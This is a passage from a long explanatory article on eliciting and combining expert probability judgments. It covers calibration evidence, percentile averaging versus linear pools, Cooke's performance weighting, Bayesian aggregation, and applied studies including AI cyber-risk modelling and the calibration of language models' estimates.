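| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

Among the 93 experts who gave usable answers to every question, the ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four outcomes, when they should have contained three. For the 1,459 lay people who did the same, the average was 0.5. Lay people in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better, with an average of 0.7.

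Experts were overconfident, but their knowledge still made a large difference. Their median forecast for UK infections was 4 million, compared with 250,000 for the public. The forecasts for deaths were closer, at 30,000 for experts and 20,000 for the public, and both were far too low.

Four questions about one pandemic are weak evidence on calibration in general. An expert who underestimated how far the virus would spread by December would probably miss on both deaths and infections, so one mistake could count twice. The researchers also derived three of the four outcomes from fatality rates that Imperial College London had estimated in October, rather than counting them directly. The wording of the questions may also have narrowed the ranges. Respondents gave a single range, and Soll and Klayman's experiments suggest that asking about each end separately would have produced wider ones.

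These experts had also answered an informal survey that the researchers advertised on social media. Specialists could also do badly when forecasting in their own field. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey in mid-March 2020 in which 18 American experts on modelling infectious disease forecast the number of reported US cases on 29 March, less than two weeks ahead. The actual figure was 139,061, higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 had thought possible.

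Some professionals are not overconfident, however. Recchia and colleagues note that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated, and cite an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts in intelligence reports, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and intelligence analysts may have to answer for their mistakes. The pump engineer may wait years for evidence on a rare fault, and so has little chance to learn from earlier forecasts.

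### What a short test can prove about one expert

Showing that experts as a group are overconfident is much easier than showing that one expert is well calibrated. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) starts with the simplest check, whether exactly 90% of an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth. With 15 questions, nobody can pass, because 90% of 15 is 13.5. A perfectly calibrated expert's chance of passing falls from 39% with ten questions to 18% with 50 and 13% with 100.

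Dharmarathne and colleagues propose an equivalence test instead, which assumes that the expert is badly calibrated unless the answers give strong evidence otherwise. An expert counts as well calibrated if their long-run hit rate is between 85% and 95%, and an expert outside those limits has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good expert's chance of passing now rises with the number of questions, but it stays below their chance under the simple check until there are about 80 questions. Even with 250 questions, an expert with a true hit rate of exactly 90% would pass only about two times in three. Dharmarathne and colleagues consider 10 to 30 questions realistic.

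Neither of the two best members of the Japanese panel passed the test. The first had 14 hits out of 16, the closest possible score to 90% with 16 questions. That score was on the borderline, where the method decides at random, and the random draw produced a fail. With so few questions, we can infer almost nothing about an expert from a failure on this test.

Cooke's calibration score often misses overconfidence when experts answer only ten questions. Some of the 27% of experts who scored above 0.05 were probably overconfident but lucky. An analyst can use ten questions to find experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but not to confirm that any expert's 90% ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time.

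Pooling many experts gives clearer evidence on overconfidence, but that evidence is less precise than 6,864 sets of answers might suggest. Everyone on a panel answers the same questions, so one surprising fact can produce a dozen misses. The archive has only 580 different questions, and the strength of the evidence depends at least as much on that number as on the number of answers.

### From calibration questions to the target question

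Colson and Cooke point out that analysts rarely find out how well the experts did on the target question. Analysts who rely on calibration questions therefore have to assume that an expert who is overconfident about beef contamination last year will also be overconfident about next year's outbreaks.

In the Australian study, the experts' information scores on the calibration questions fell between the two rounds, while their ranges on the target questions narrowed. Hemming and colleagues attribute this to the wording, because the target questions gave the number of aircraft that another country had lost and asked how many Australia would lose. They recommend using the same format for both sets of questions. If wording can move the two sets of answers in opposite directions, a score on one set is an uncertain guide to the other.

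Most target questions are also about the future or something nobody has measured, whereas calibration questions usually have answers that already exist. In the Australian study, all but two of the calibration questions were about past events. Hemming and colleagues repeat advice from Cooke and others that questions about the past are probably a poorer guide to how well experts judge the future.

The choice of calibration questions could also make experts look worse than they are. An analyst who looks for facts that experts don't know may choose surprising ones. Block and Harper's students were overconfident only about unfamiliar quantities, so unusually hard questions could account for part of the overconfidence in the archive. To avoid this, the analyst could draw questions at random from a database, such as recorded fault rates for every pump the manufacturer sells.

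The studies are not a random sample of expert judgment, because they come from organisations that were willing to pay for calibration questions and from experts who agreed to be scored. Experts who expect to do badly may be less willing to take part, in which case the archive would understate overconfidence. But many of the panels worked on subjects such as volcanoes and terrorism, where experts seldom learn whether they were right. Experts who get regular feedback, such as an engineer who sees fault reports every month, might do better.

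## Combining several experts into one prior

An analyst who questions several experts usually needs a single prior. Suppose a colleague of the pump engineer gives percentiles of 60, 105, 150, 225 and 420, three times the engineer's. The analyst could average the two sets of answers, give more weight to whichever engineer did better on the calibration questions, or ask the two to discuss the pump until they agree.

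### Two ways to average

The simplest method is to average the percentiles. The two 5th percentiles, 20 and 60, average to 40, and the other averages are 70, 100, 150 and 280. A linear pool averages probabilities instead. For each possible rate, the analyst averages the probabilities the two engineers assign to the true rate being below it, which requires a complete curve for each engineer. The table uses the lognormal curve from earlier for the engineer and the same curve with every value tripled for the colleague.

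| | 5th | 50th | 95th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20 | 52 | 136 | 61 |
| Colleague | 59 | 155 | 407 | 184 |
| Averaged percentiles | 39 | 103 | 272 | 123 |
| Linear pool | 24 | 89 | 330 | 123 |

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that averaging experts' percentiles always gives the same mean as a linear pool, which averages their probabilities, but a lower variance. When the analyst averages percentiles, the width of the 90% range is the average width of the experts' own 90% ranges, however far apart those ranges are. A linear pool has more spread because it also counts the experts' disagreement as uncertainty, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

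Cooke and colleagues call percentile averaging a "rather severe mistake" and give an extreme example. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool of piecewise-uniform distributions gives 5 to 6 a probability below 0.5% and puts about 90% of the probability in the two ranges the experts named.

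Sometimes, though, the truth lies between the experts' estimates. If one engineer tends to guess too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel when the analyst averages their percentiles. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Busetti in which this method did better than the linear pool when individual forecasts had large biases. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found percentile averaging preferable overall. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging percentiles also preserves the shape of the experts' curves if they differ only in position and scale. By contrast, a linear pool of two distant bell curves has two peaks. Most applications still use the linear pool.

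### Why the experts' own calibration matters

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, while averaging the percentiles of overconfident forecasters can leave the result too narrow. Suppose the experts on a large panel make bell-shaped errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between experts because they share some evidence. The table shows how often the 90% ranges would contain the truth.

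| Width of experts' ranges | Individual experts | Averaged percentiles | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Half the correct width | 59% | 76% | 96% |

Both methods raise the hit rate because some of the experts' errors cancel out. Averaging percentiles comes closer to 90% than the linear pool when the experts are well calibrated, but the linear pool comes closer when they are overconfident. The typical expert in the archive of classical-model studies has a hit rate of 50% to 60%, similar to the overconfident experts in the second row.

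The archive's results fit this pattern. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports that averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 of 49 studies, and below 0.001 in 15. In an earlier analysis of 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that the lowest score for any equally weighted linear pool was 0.04. Averaged percentiles were more informative in 32 of those 33 studies, but mostly because they were overconfident.

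Other methods fall between percentile averaging and the linear pool. *Angular Combining* averages the experts' cumulative curves at an angle, rather than horizontally as in percentile averaging or vertically as in the linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) transforms the linear pool so that it can become narrower or wider. Someone still has to choose the angle or the transformation, and ten calibration questions give little basis for the choice.

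The choice of average affects the best estimate as well as the range. When the 48 food safety experts estimated how many beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*, the average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. The median of the linear pool was close to 200, because a few very high answers raise an average much more than they raise the median of a pool.

Cooke and colleagues compared such estimates on 570 calibration questions. Averaged medians typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the median of an equally weighted pool, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of a pool weighted by performance. The pools' errors were therefore about 32% and 39% smaller, although Cooke and colleagues describe the improvements as 46% and 65%. The 39% figure overstates the benefit of performance weighting, because the weights came from the same questions. Averaged medians are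 also a weak baseline, since taking the middle one of the 48 medians would also have limited the effect of the high answers.

### Weighting experts by performance

Analysts who use the classical model usually give the experts unequal weights in the linear pool. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each expert's calibration score by their information score.
2. Choose a cut-off, and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it.
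3. Divide each remaining product by the total of these products, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Use the weights to average the experts' probabilities.

The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different values and scoring each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score (calibration times information). Because of the cut-off, experts also get their best expected score over many questions by stating what they believe.

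Colson and Cooke give an example from a study of the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about matters such as commercial fish catches. One had a calibration score of 0.454 and an information score of about 0.27, for a product of 0.124. Another had a much higher information score, about 0.70, but a calibration score of only 0.0965, for a product of 0.068. These two received 65% and 35% of the weight. The other seven had calibration scores below 0.001 and received none. Even without a cut-off, they would together have received less than 1% of the weight.

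The weighted pool's calibration score was 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equally weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average, but the two pools gave similar median estimates of the damage.

These are "global" weights, which stay the same for every question. Analysts more often use "item" weights, which depend on how informative an expert is on each question. If the pump engineer gave an unusually wide range for one type of seal, the engineer's weight on that question would fall. A single expert received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies with item weights, and in 15 with global weights. Colson and Cooke explain that this usually happens because adding a second expert, even one who had done reasonably well, would not improve the pool's score.

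### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weighting nearly always scores best on the questions used to set the weights, so a fair test needs other questions. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation. They calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's calibration questions and scored the pool on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights and two for the test, and they averaged the results over all 45.

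The weighted pool had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two kinds of pool were equally good, the chance of this happening in at least 42 studies would be about two in ten million. The weighted pools scored higher because they were more informative. They were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

This gap in calibration is more serious than it looks, because two or three test questions are barely enough to tell a good pool from an overconfident one. With so few, a pool would score about 0.54 on average if its 90% ranges contained the truth nearly 90% of the time, and about 0.43 if they did so about 75% of the time. These rough estimates assume that neither pool tends to guess too high or too low. Cooke and colleagues conclude that weighting makes pools more informative "without sacrificing statistical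 accuracy", but judging by these figures, it seems to sacrifice some.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score in the 33 earlier studies, from an average of 0.5, which corresponds to ranges about 40% narrower. Narrowing the equally weighted pool's ranges by that much would have lowered its hit rate to about 63%, assuming a bell curve, well below the weighted pool's 75%. Performance weighting therefore finds better experts, but a prior that takes the weighted pool's 90% range at face value may still be too narrow.

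The benefit of weighting experts unequally depends mainly on how well calibrated the best expert is. The weighted pool's combined score was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted pool when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was below 0.5.

### The case against performance weights

Earlier validations gave conflicting results. Colson and Cooke's 2017 review describes several in which researchers removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the removed answer. In the first, Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues later tested nearly every possible split of the questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage, with the weighted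 pool's median closer to the truth 74% of the time.

Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, weights based on the likelihood of these results would be equal, and the pool would give heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives tails only 32%. Whichever toss the analyst removes, the pool gives its actual result a probability of 32% instead of 50%.

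The example shows that the bias can be large when the results are perfectly balanced. But averaged over all possible results of ten tosses, the test is fair to weights calculated from nine. The example also shows how much a single result can change the weights when there are few questions, which critics also complain about.

The weights in a 2018 study of ice sheets were clearly unstable. The study had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. The researchers accept that their cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study. In a bachelor's thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*, De Nooy (2025) analysed the 49 studies and found that pools became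 more stable as the number of experts rose, but that more calibration questions made only some kinds of pool more stable.

A pool that does well on the calibration questions may not do well on other questions. In a study called San Diego, with eight experts and ten questions, the performance-weighted pool had a combined score of 0.61 on the questions that set the weights, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. But in cross-validation it did worse than equal weights, no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts could run cross-validation before choosing a pool, and use equal weights where performance weights fail this check.

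Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, object that experts who have read the same evidence tend to make similar errors, but a weighted pool treats their answers as separate opinions. They also object to the extra work that calibration questions require, and to panels in which one person ends up with all the weight.

Cooke and colleagues reply mainly with the test described earlier, in which they shuffled answers between the members of each panel. Shuffling cannot change an equally weighted pool, which is the same whoever gave each answer, but it changed the experts' scores by more than luck could explain in most panels. They conclude that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. This does not follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to identify the best ones, and equal weights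 could then still be safer. Despite its weaknesses, cross-validation is better evidence for performance weights because it tests the pools themselves.

### Agreeing on one distribution

The analyst cannot learn from a formula why the engineer's median is 50 and the colleague's is 150. If the colleague is counting faults in pumps on standby, the analyst should clarify the question and ask again. If the colleague knows about a bad batch of seals, the engineer might raise all five percentiles after hearing about it. Averaging the original answers would include a misunderstanding or an uninformed answer in the prior.

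In SHELF, experts discuss such differences and then agree on a distribution for a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has heard the whole discussion. They can accept this distribution without giving up their own views. Wilson and colleagues point out that the observer gives the prior a clear meaning, whereas a pooled distribution doesn't represent any particular person's beliefs. They also warn that confident or senior experts may dominate the discussion, and that a workshop covering several quantities can take days.

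In IDEA and EFSA's Delphi method, experts share evidence but don't have to agree. The analyst then averages their final private answers, often with performance weights in IDEA and usually with equal weights in Delphi. The more evidence the experts share, the weaker their agreement is as a sign that they are right, because they may all be repeating the same mistake.

### Treating the experts' answers as data

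A Bayesian analyst starts with their own prior and updates it with the experts' percentiles, treating these as measurements. To do this, the analyst must decide how likely the experts would be to give those answers for each possible true value, which is difficult. If ten experts had independent bell-shaped errors of equal size, the combined standard deviation would be less than a third of each expert's own. Hartley and French (2020) say in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* that early models often produced such narrow results.

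Wilson and colleagues avoid this by grouping experts with similar backgrounds or reasoning. In their model, each expert's median varies around a group median, and the group medians vary around an overall median. The distances from the median to the 5th and 95th percentiles vary in the same way, but on a logarithmic scale so that the percentiles stay in order. A computer then simulates the combined distribution, whose spread does not shrink to zero as more experts join.

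A made-up example about whether a pump will fail in a flash flood shows the effect of grouping experts by their reasons. Eight experts with similar reasons give probabilities that average 41%, and two with different reasons average 10%. Weighting all ten experts equally gives 35%. The single-event version of the model gives 30%, because it counts the eight similar answers as fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence.

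They also compared their model for percentiles with other methods on 45 older studies, without grouping the experts. On the logarithmic score, they estimated a 99.9% probability that their model was better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability that it was better than performance weights. They still say their method outperforms the classical model. They also calculated the performance weights by removing one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair. The comparison therefore does not settle whether their model is better than performance weights, but it suggests that a Bayesian analyst can do about as well without calibration questions.

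Hartley and French use calibration questions to correct experts instead of excluding them. Their model estimates how much to stretch each expert's distances from the median to the 5th and 95th percentiles, then combines the corrected answers. They tried it on an Arkansas study of children's health insurance, in which four experts gave all five percentiles. The experts' 90% ranges missed 58% of the true values on the calibration questions. The model typically stretched the lower distances by a factor of 1.3 to 3.6 and the upper ones by 2.0 to 11.4, depending on the expert.

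For one target question, about how many adolescents would have a routine health visit, the methods gave these 90% ranges:

| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Equal weights | 10.4 | 36.4 |
| Bayesian model | 7.8 | 41.6 |

Hartley and French had no true value to compare these ranges with, and they do not claim that their model is better. But when experts have missed more than half of the true values, widening their ranges is easier to defend than using a method that may drop the expert who disagrees. Here, performance weighting excluded the expert with the highest estimate.

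Hartley and French also used the Arkansas answers to test whether the quartiles mattered. Adding the quartiles when estimating the stretching factors changed cumulative probabilities by at most seven percentage points across 18 target questions. Using the quartiles in place of the 5th and 95th percentiles throughout changed some by up to 16 points. They consider even the larger differences small and suggest that three percentiles may be enough, but 16 points could easily change a decision that depends on the chance of exceeding a limit. Colson and Cooke found no link across their 33 studies between the number of percentiles and how well performance weights did in cross-validation. There is therefore little evidence that the quartiles help when combining experts, but neither analysis tested whether they improve the middle of the final distribution.

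## Applied studies in medicine, plant health and AI risk

An applied study can show whether experts are willing and able to answer the questions, how much work that takes and how the answers affect a decision. It rarely shows whether the experts were right, which has to be checked with calibration questions or against later data.

### Surgery for obstetric fistula

An obstetric fistula is a hole between the vagina and the bladder or rectum, usually caused by labour obstructed for days. Surgeons can repair it, but most studies follow patients for only a couple of weeks afterwards, partly because many live far from the clinic. Colson, Adhikari and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, used the classical model to estimate the long-term results of repair. Their eight experts were full-time fistula surgeons who had each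 handled more than 500 cases. Two researchers interviewed each surgeon in person at a conference in Dhaka in November 2012.

The questions described five patients, such as a 22-year-old with a small fistula and weakness in both feet. The surgeons estimated how many of 1,000 such patients would have a long-term disability if untreated, or if treated in a high-income country, in a specialised fistula centre in a low-income country, or in a district hospital that sees few cases. Three questions about deaths brought the total to 23 target questions, and there were also ten calibration questions. For every question, the surgeons gave a median, a 50% range and a 90% range, which together give the five percentiles. Colson and colleagues do not name a fitted curve, but the usual choice in the classical model is the piecewise-uniform distribution.

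For specialised centres, the performance-weighted pool had medians of 3 to 11 disabled patients per 1,000, depending on the case, and 95th percentiles of 163 to 272. The article reports the medians as success rates of 98.9% to 99.7%.

When a distribution is this lopsided, the median is a poor guide to how many disabled patients a programme should expect. Suppose the 5th percentile is close to zero, the median is 10 and the 95th percentile is 200. Spreading the probability evenly between these percentiles, with the usual 10% extension at the top, gives a mean of about 60. Adding quartiles of 3 and 40 lowers the mean to about 43, which is still more than four times the median.

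The surgeons expected better results than published studies have reported. In a review that Colson and colleagues cite, an average of 70% of patients had no incontinence after surgery, ranging from 42% to 92% across studies. That average leaves 300 patients per 1,000 incontinent, which is above the pool's 95th percentile for all five cases. Colson and colleagues give several reasons why the figures aren't directly comparable. For example, the published studies may include many patients whose earlier repairs had failed, and continence can improve after a study ends. These reasons could explain the whole gap, but surgeons may also overrate the kind of operation they perform, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

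The ten calibration questions do little to show whether a surgeon is too hopeful about surgery, because they were about how common fistula is in different populations and about related measures of maternal health. Compared with equal weights, performance weighting based on these questions lowered the median for all 23 target questions, making every estimate more optimistic, and narrowed the 90% range for 21 of them.

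This affected at least one recommendation. The surgeons disagreed about the 22-year-old's prospects in a district hospital. Some thought it would have what it needed to treat her, and others thought its doctors would be too unskilled. The weighted pool showed little difference between the district hospital and the specialised centre, which is close to the first group's view. Colson and colleagues then suggest helping district hospitals to treat relatively simple cases like hers. Visits to a few district hospitals would probably settle the surgeons' disagreement better than scores on questions about prevalence.

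The surgeons gave wider ranges for patients in district hospitals and untreated patients, whom they rarely or never see. The wider ranges are reassuring but may still be too narrow. Block and Harper's students also widened their ranges for unfamiliar quantities, but not by enough. Researchers could check the surgeons' answers about specialised centres by following patients for several years, but they could not ethically withhold treatment from women to check the answers about untreated patients.

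### A plant disease in Europe

*Xylella fastidiosa* is a bacterium that sap-feeding insects carry between plants. It damages olives, almonds, vines and many other species, and was first reported in the European Union in 2013, in southern Italy. The European Commission asked EFSA to update its risk assessment so that the Commission could revise its control measures if necessary. That update is Bragard, Dehnen‐Schmutz and colleagues (2019), *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*.

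EFSA's panel used data where it could. It mapped the areas at risk using records of where the bacterium already lives, and used inoculation experiments to estimate how long infected plants show no symptoms. Experts supplied some inputs for a model of how the disease spreads within an orchard, and estimated lost yield for crops such as olives, almonds and citrus fruit. They first agreed on the 1st and 99th percentiles, then on the median and quartiles. The middle three percentiles are the same as in the five-percentile format, but the end points are more extreme.

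With more extreme end points, the results depend less on the analyst's assumptions about the tails. The range from the 1st to the 99th percentile leaves 2% of the probability outside it, compared with 10% for the range from the 5th to the 95th. For the pump, raising the upper limit by 100 units would raise the highest possible mean by one unit instead of five. An analyst can also score the 1st and 99th percentiles, but not SHELF's "plausible limits".

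The drawback is a wider gap between the quartiles and the end points. Suppose the pump engineer gave a 99th percentile of 200 instead of a 95th percentile of 140. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly between the upper quartile of 75 and 200, the chance of a rate above 140 is 12.5%, though the engineer would have put it at 5%.

A more serious problem is that people often give much the same outer values whatever probability the analyst asks for. If the engineer would answer 140 for either the 95th or the 99th percentile, the analyst's choice of percentile alone determines the tail. A lognormal curve with a median of 50 gives a 5% chance of a rate above 140 if 140 is the 95th percentile, and a 1% chance if it is the 99th. In the second case, the curve's 95th percentile is only 104.

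Calibration questions are less likely to expose such a mistake when the end points are extreme. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten questions, an average of only 0.2 true values will fall outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The analyst would need 100 questions to expect one true value in each tail, compared with 20 for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The end points may also have little influence on the fitted curve, even though the experts may spend much of the session on them. Under the criterion that SHELF's software uses, an error on the logarithmic scale counts about 220 times as much at the median of a lognormal curve as at the 1st or 99th percentile.

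In the EFSA opinion, estimated yield loss was highest for olives, lower for almonds and citrus fruit, and lowest for grapes. In the orchard model, removing plants within 50 metres could eradicate an outbreak if growers controlled the insects very well. A radius of 100 metres worked better, but could still fail if insect control was poor and detection slow. These results depend on field data from Italy as well as on the experts' estimates, so finding out how much the estimates matter requires running the model again with different ones.

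The yield estimates will probably never be fully tested. They apply to a scenario in which the bacterium has already spread to every part of the EU where it could live, and a single species of insect carries it. The bacterium will not spread that far if the control measures work. Harvests in the infected parts of Italy could provide a partial check on the olive estimates.

### From AI test scores to the risk of cyberattacks

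AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One of these, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles. A benchmark score shows what a model can do, but not how much harm it would cause if criminals used it. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to link benchmark scores to harm.

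The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group, having tricked its way into a large company's systems, would succeed in creating and deploying malware with the help of a language model. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without such help. The researchers then showed them five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and gave a single probability, with no range. An analyst can't use a single figure such as 33% as a prior for the criminals' success rate, because it doesn't show how far new data should move the estimate.

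Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then removed answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining estimates of the chance of success were 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts worked in two separate groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave 40%, 55% and 60% before their discussion and 55%, 60% and 60% after it. The two in the other group gave 32% and 35% before and 33% each after. Each group had come close to a consensus, but the two were about 25 percentage points apart. Members of the first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while members of the second thought that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle. With only one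 group, Murray and colleagues would have seen a narrow spread of opinion and might have concluded that the experts knew the answer.

A larger study followed in December 2025. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals encrypt or steal data and demand payment. The model of this attack has ten factors, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

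The experts used IDEA's four-step question, so they chose their own confidence levels. Ten factors at five levels of AI ability would require 50 answers from each expert in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. The process still takes weeks or months of part-time work, and the study covered only one type of attack.

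### How the estimates enter a Bayesian network

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* how the analysts turn the answers into distributions. They fit a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each other quantity. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution rescaled to run from a lower limit *a* to an upper limit *b*. If its mode, or most likely value, is *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The analysts use the expert's best guess as the mode and choose *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the expert's range and confidence level as closely as possible.

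For the pump, a PERT distribution with limits of 0 and 200 and a mode of 50 has a 90% range of 15 to 131, not far from the engineer's 20 to 140. But its median is 63, so if an expert's best guess was really a median, this method would shift the middle of the distribution upwards. The tail is also thin, with a 99th percentile of 156, compared with 203 for the lognormal curve. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, and would model extreme losses separately.

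The distributions then enter a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The benchmark scores are at the top, because every other factor depends on what the AI can do. Once the analyst has fixed the scores, a computer estimates the yearly damage by simulation:

1. It picks one of the experts at random.
2. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
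3. It multiplies the chances of success at each step to get the chance that a whole attack succeeds, then multiplies this by the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack.
4. It repeats the process many times.

The result is an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions for total damage. Using one expert's answers at a time keeps a pessimist's high answers together, so an optimist's low answers don't offset them.

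Within each run, however, the computer draws the factors independently. Suppose it multiplies four factors, each as uncertain as the pump's fault rate under the lognormal curve. The 95th percentile of the product would be about 7 times its median if the factors' errors were independent, but about 48 times if all four errors moved together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider independence rarely justified in this field. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But asking experts how each pair of factors is related would take 45 questions for ten factors, and few experts would have the patience to answer them all.

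The researchers' checks found that one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability. The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures whether experts allow for disagreement, which is different from calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

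Real losses could provide a better check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, that is strong evidence against the model. Jackson and colleagues are less hopeful, because estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to check the baseline, which is how often attacks succeed without AI. The December study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It shows that experts can fill in such a model with considerable effort, but not that the result is accurate.

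### Language models in place of experts

Nine experts had taken weeks to cover one type of attack, and the December study included nine. The researchers therefore asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate AI's effect on all nine types, using five invented expert personas. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

Both human experts and the model made estimates for the ransomware attack on small companies. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human estimates in some cases gave an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's. The experts became less certain about total risk as the assumed AI became more capable,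 but the model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

The five personas agreed with each other more than the nine people did. Since all five came from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

In two of the nine types of attack, the estimated risk fell when the attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. This was partly because the model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the model had also replaced some very lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean. Replacing the pump engineer's lognormal curve, which has a mean of 61, with a narrow symmetrical curve around 50 would reduce the expected number of faults by nearly a fifth but hardly change the median. Ranges that are too narrow can therefore distort the best estimate of a total as well as its uncertainty.

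Models can agree with human experts and still be inaccurate. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 averages and proportions from real data on health, salaries and company finance. Most questions combined conditions at random so that the models could not simply recall an answer. For example, one asked for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Qwen3-235B.

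The models' priors were typically about as accurate as an estimate from five randomly chosen records. The prior from o4-mini, one of the best models in the test, was closer to the truth than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the salary questions. The priors were more useful when combined with data. With five records, o4-mini's prior gave a better estimate than a flat prior about 70% of the time in all three fields. With 30 records, it still helped on 82% of the finance questions but made no difference on the health questions.

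The priors were not well calibrated. All the models tended to guess too high, so more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. On the finance questions, too many also fell in the highest quarter, which is a sign of overconfidence. Even for the best models, the range that contained 80% of the true values on these questions extended three standard deviations on either side of the mean. For a well-calibrated normal distribution it would extend only 1.28, so the standard deviations were less than half as large as they should have been, at least for roughly bell-shaped priors.

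Renda and colleagues also asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for priors in three forms: the parameters of a distribution, a mean and standard deviation, and the same five percentiles used in this format. The choice of form made no important difference to accuracy or calibration. They based their calibration measure on how many true values fell in each quarter of the distribution, so it does not show how often the 90% ranges contained the true value.

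In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The answers were powers of ten, and the models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

The requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Alpert and Raiffa's students had shown much the same pattern in 1969. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it draws on only part of its own distribution each time it answers, which resembles the theory that people rely on a few cases from memory.

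GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges were worse than ranges built from the probabilities it gave to each whole-number answer. The researchers could read off these probabilities because a language model assigns one to each possible next piece of text. The ranges built this way contained the right answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level.

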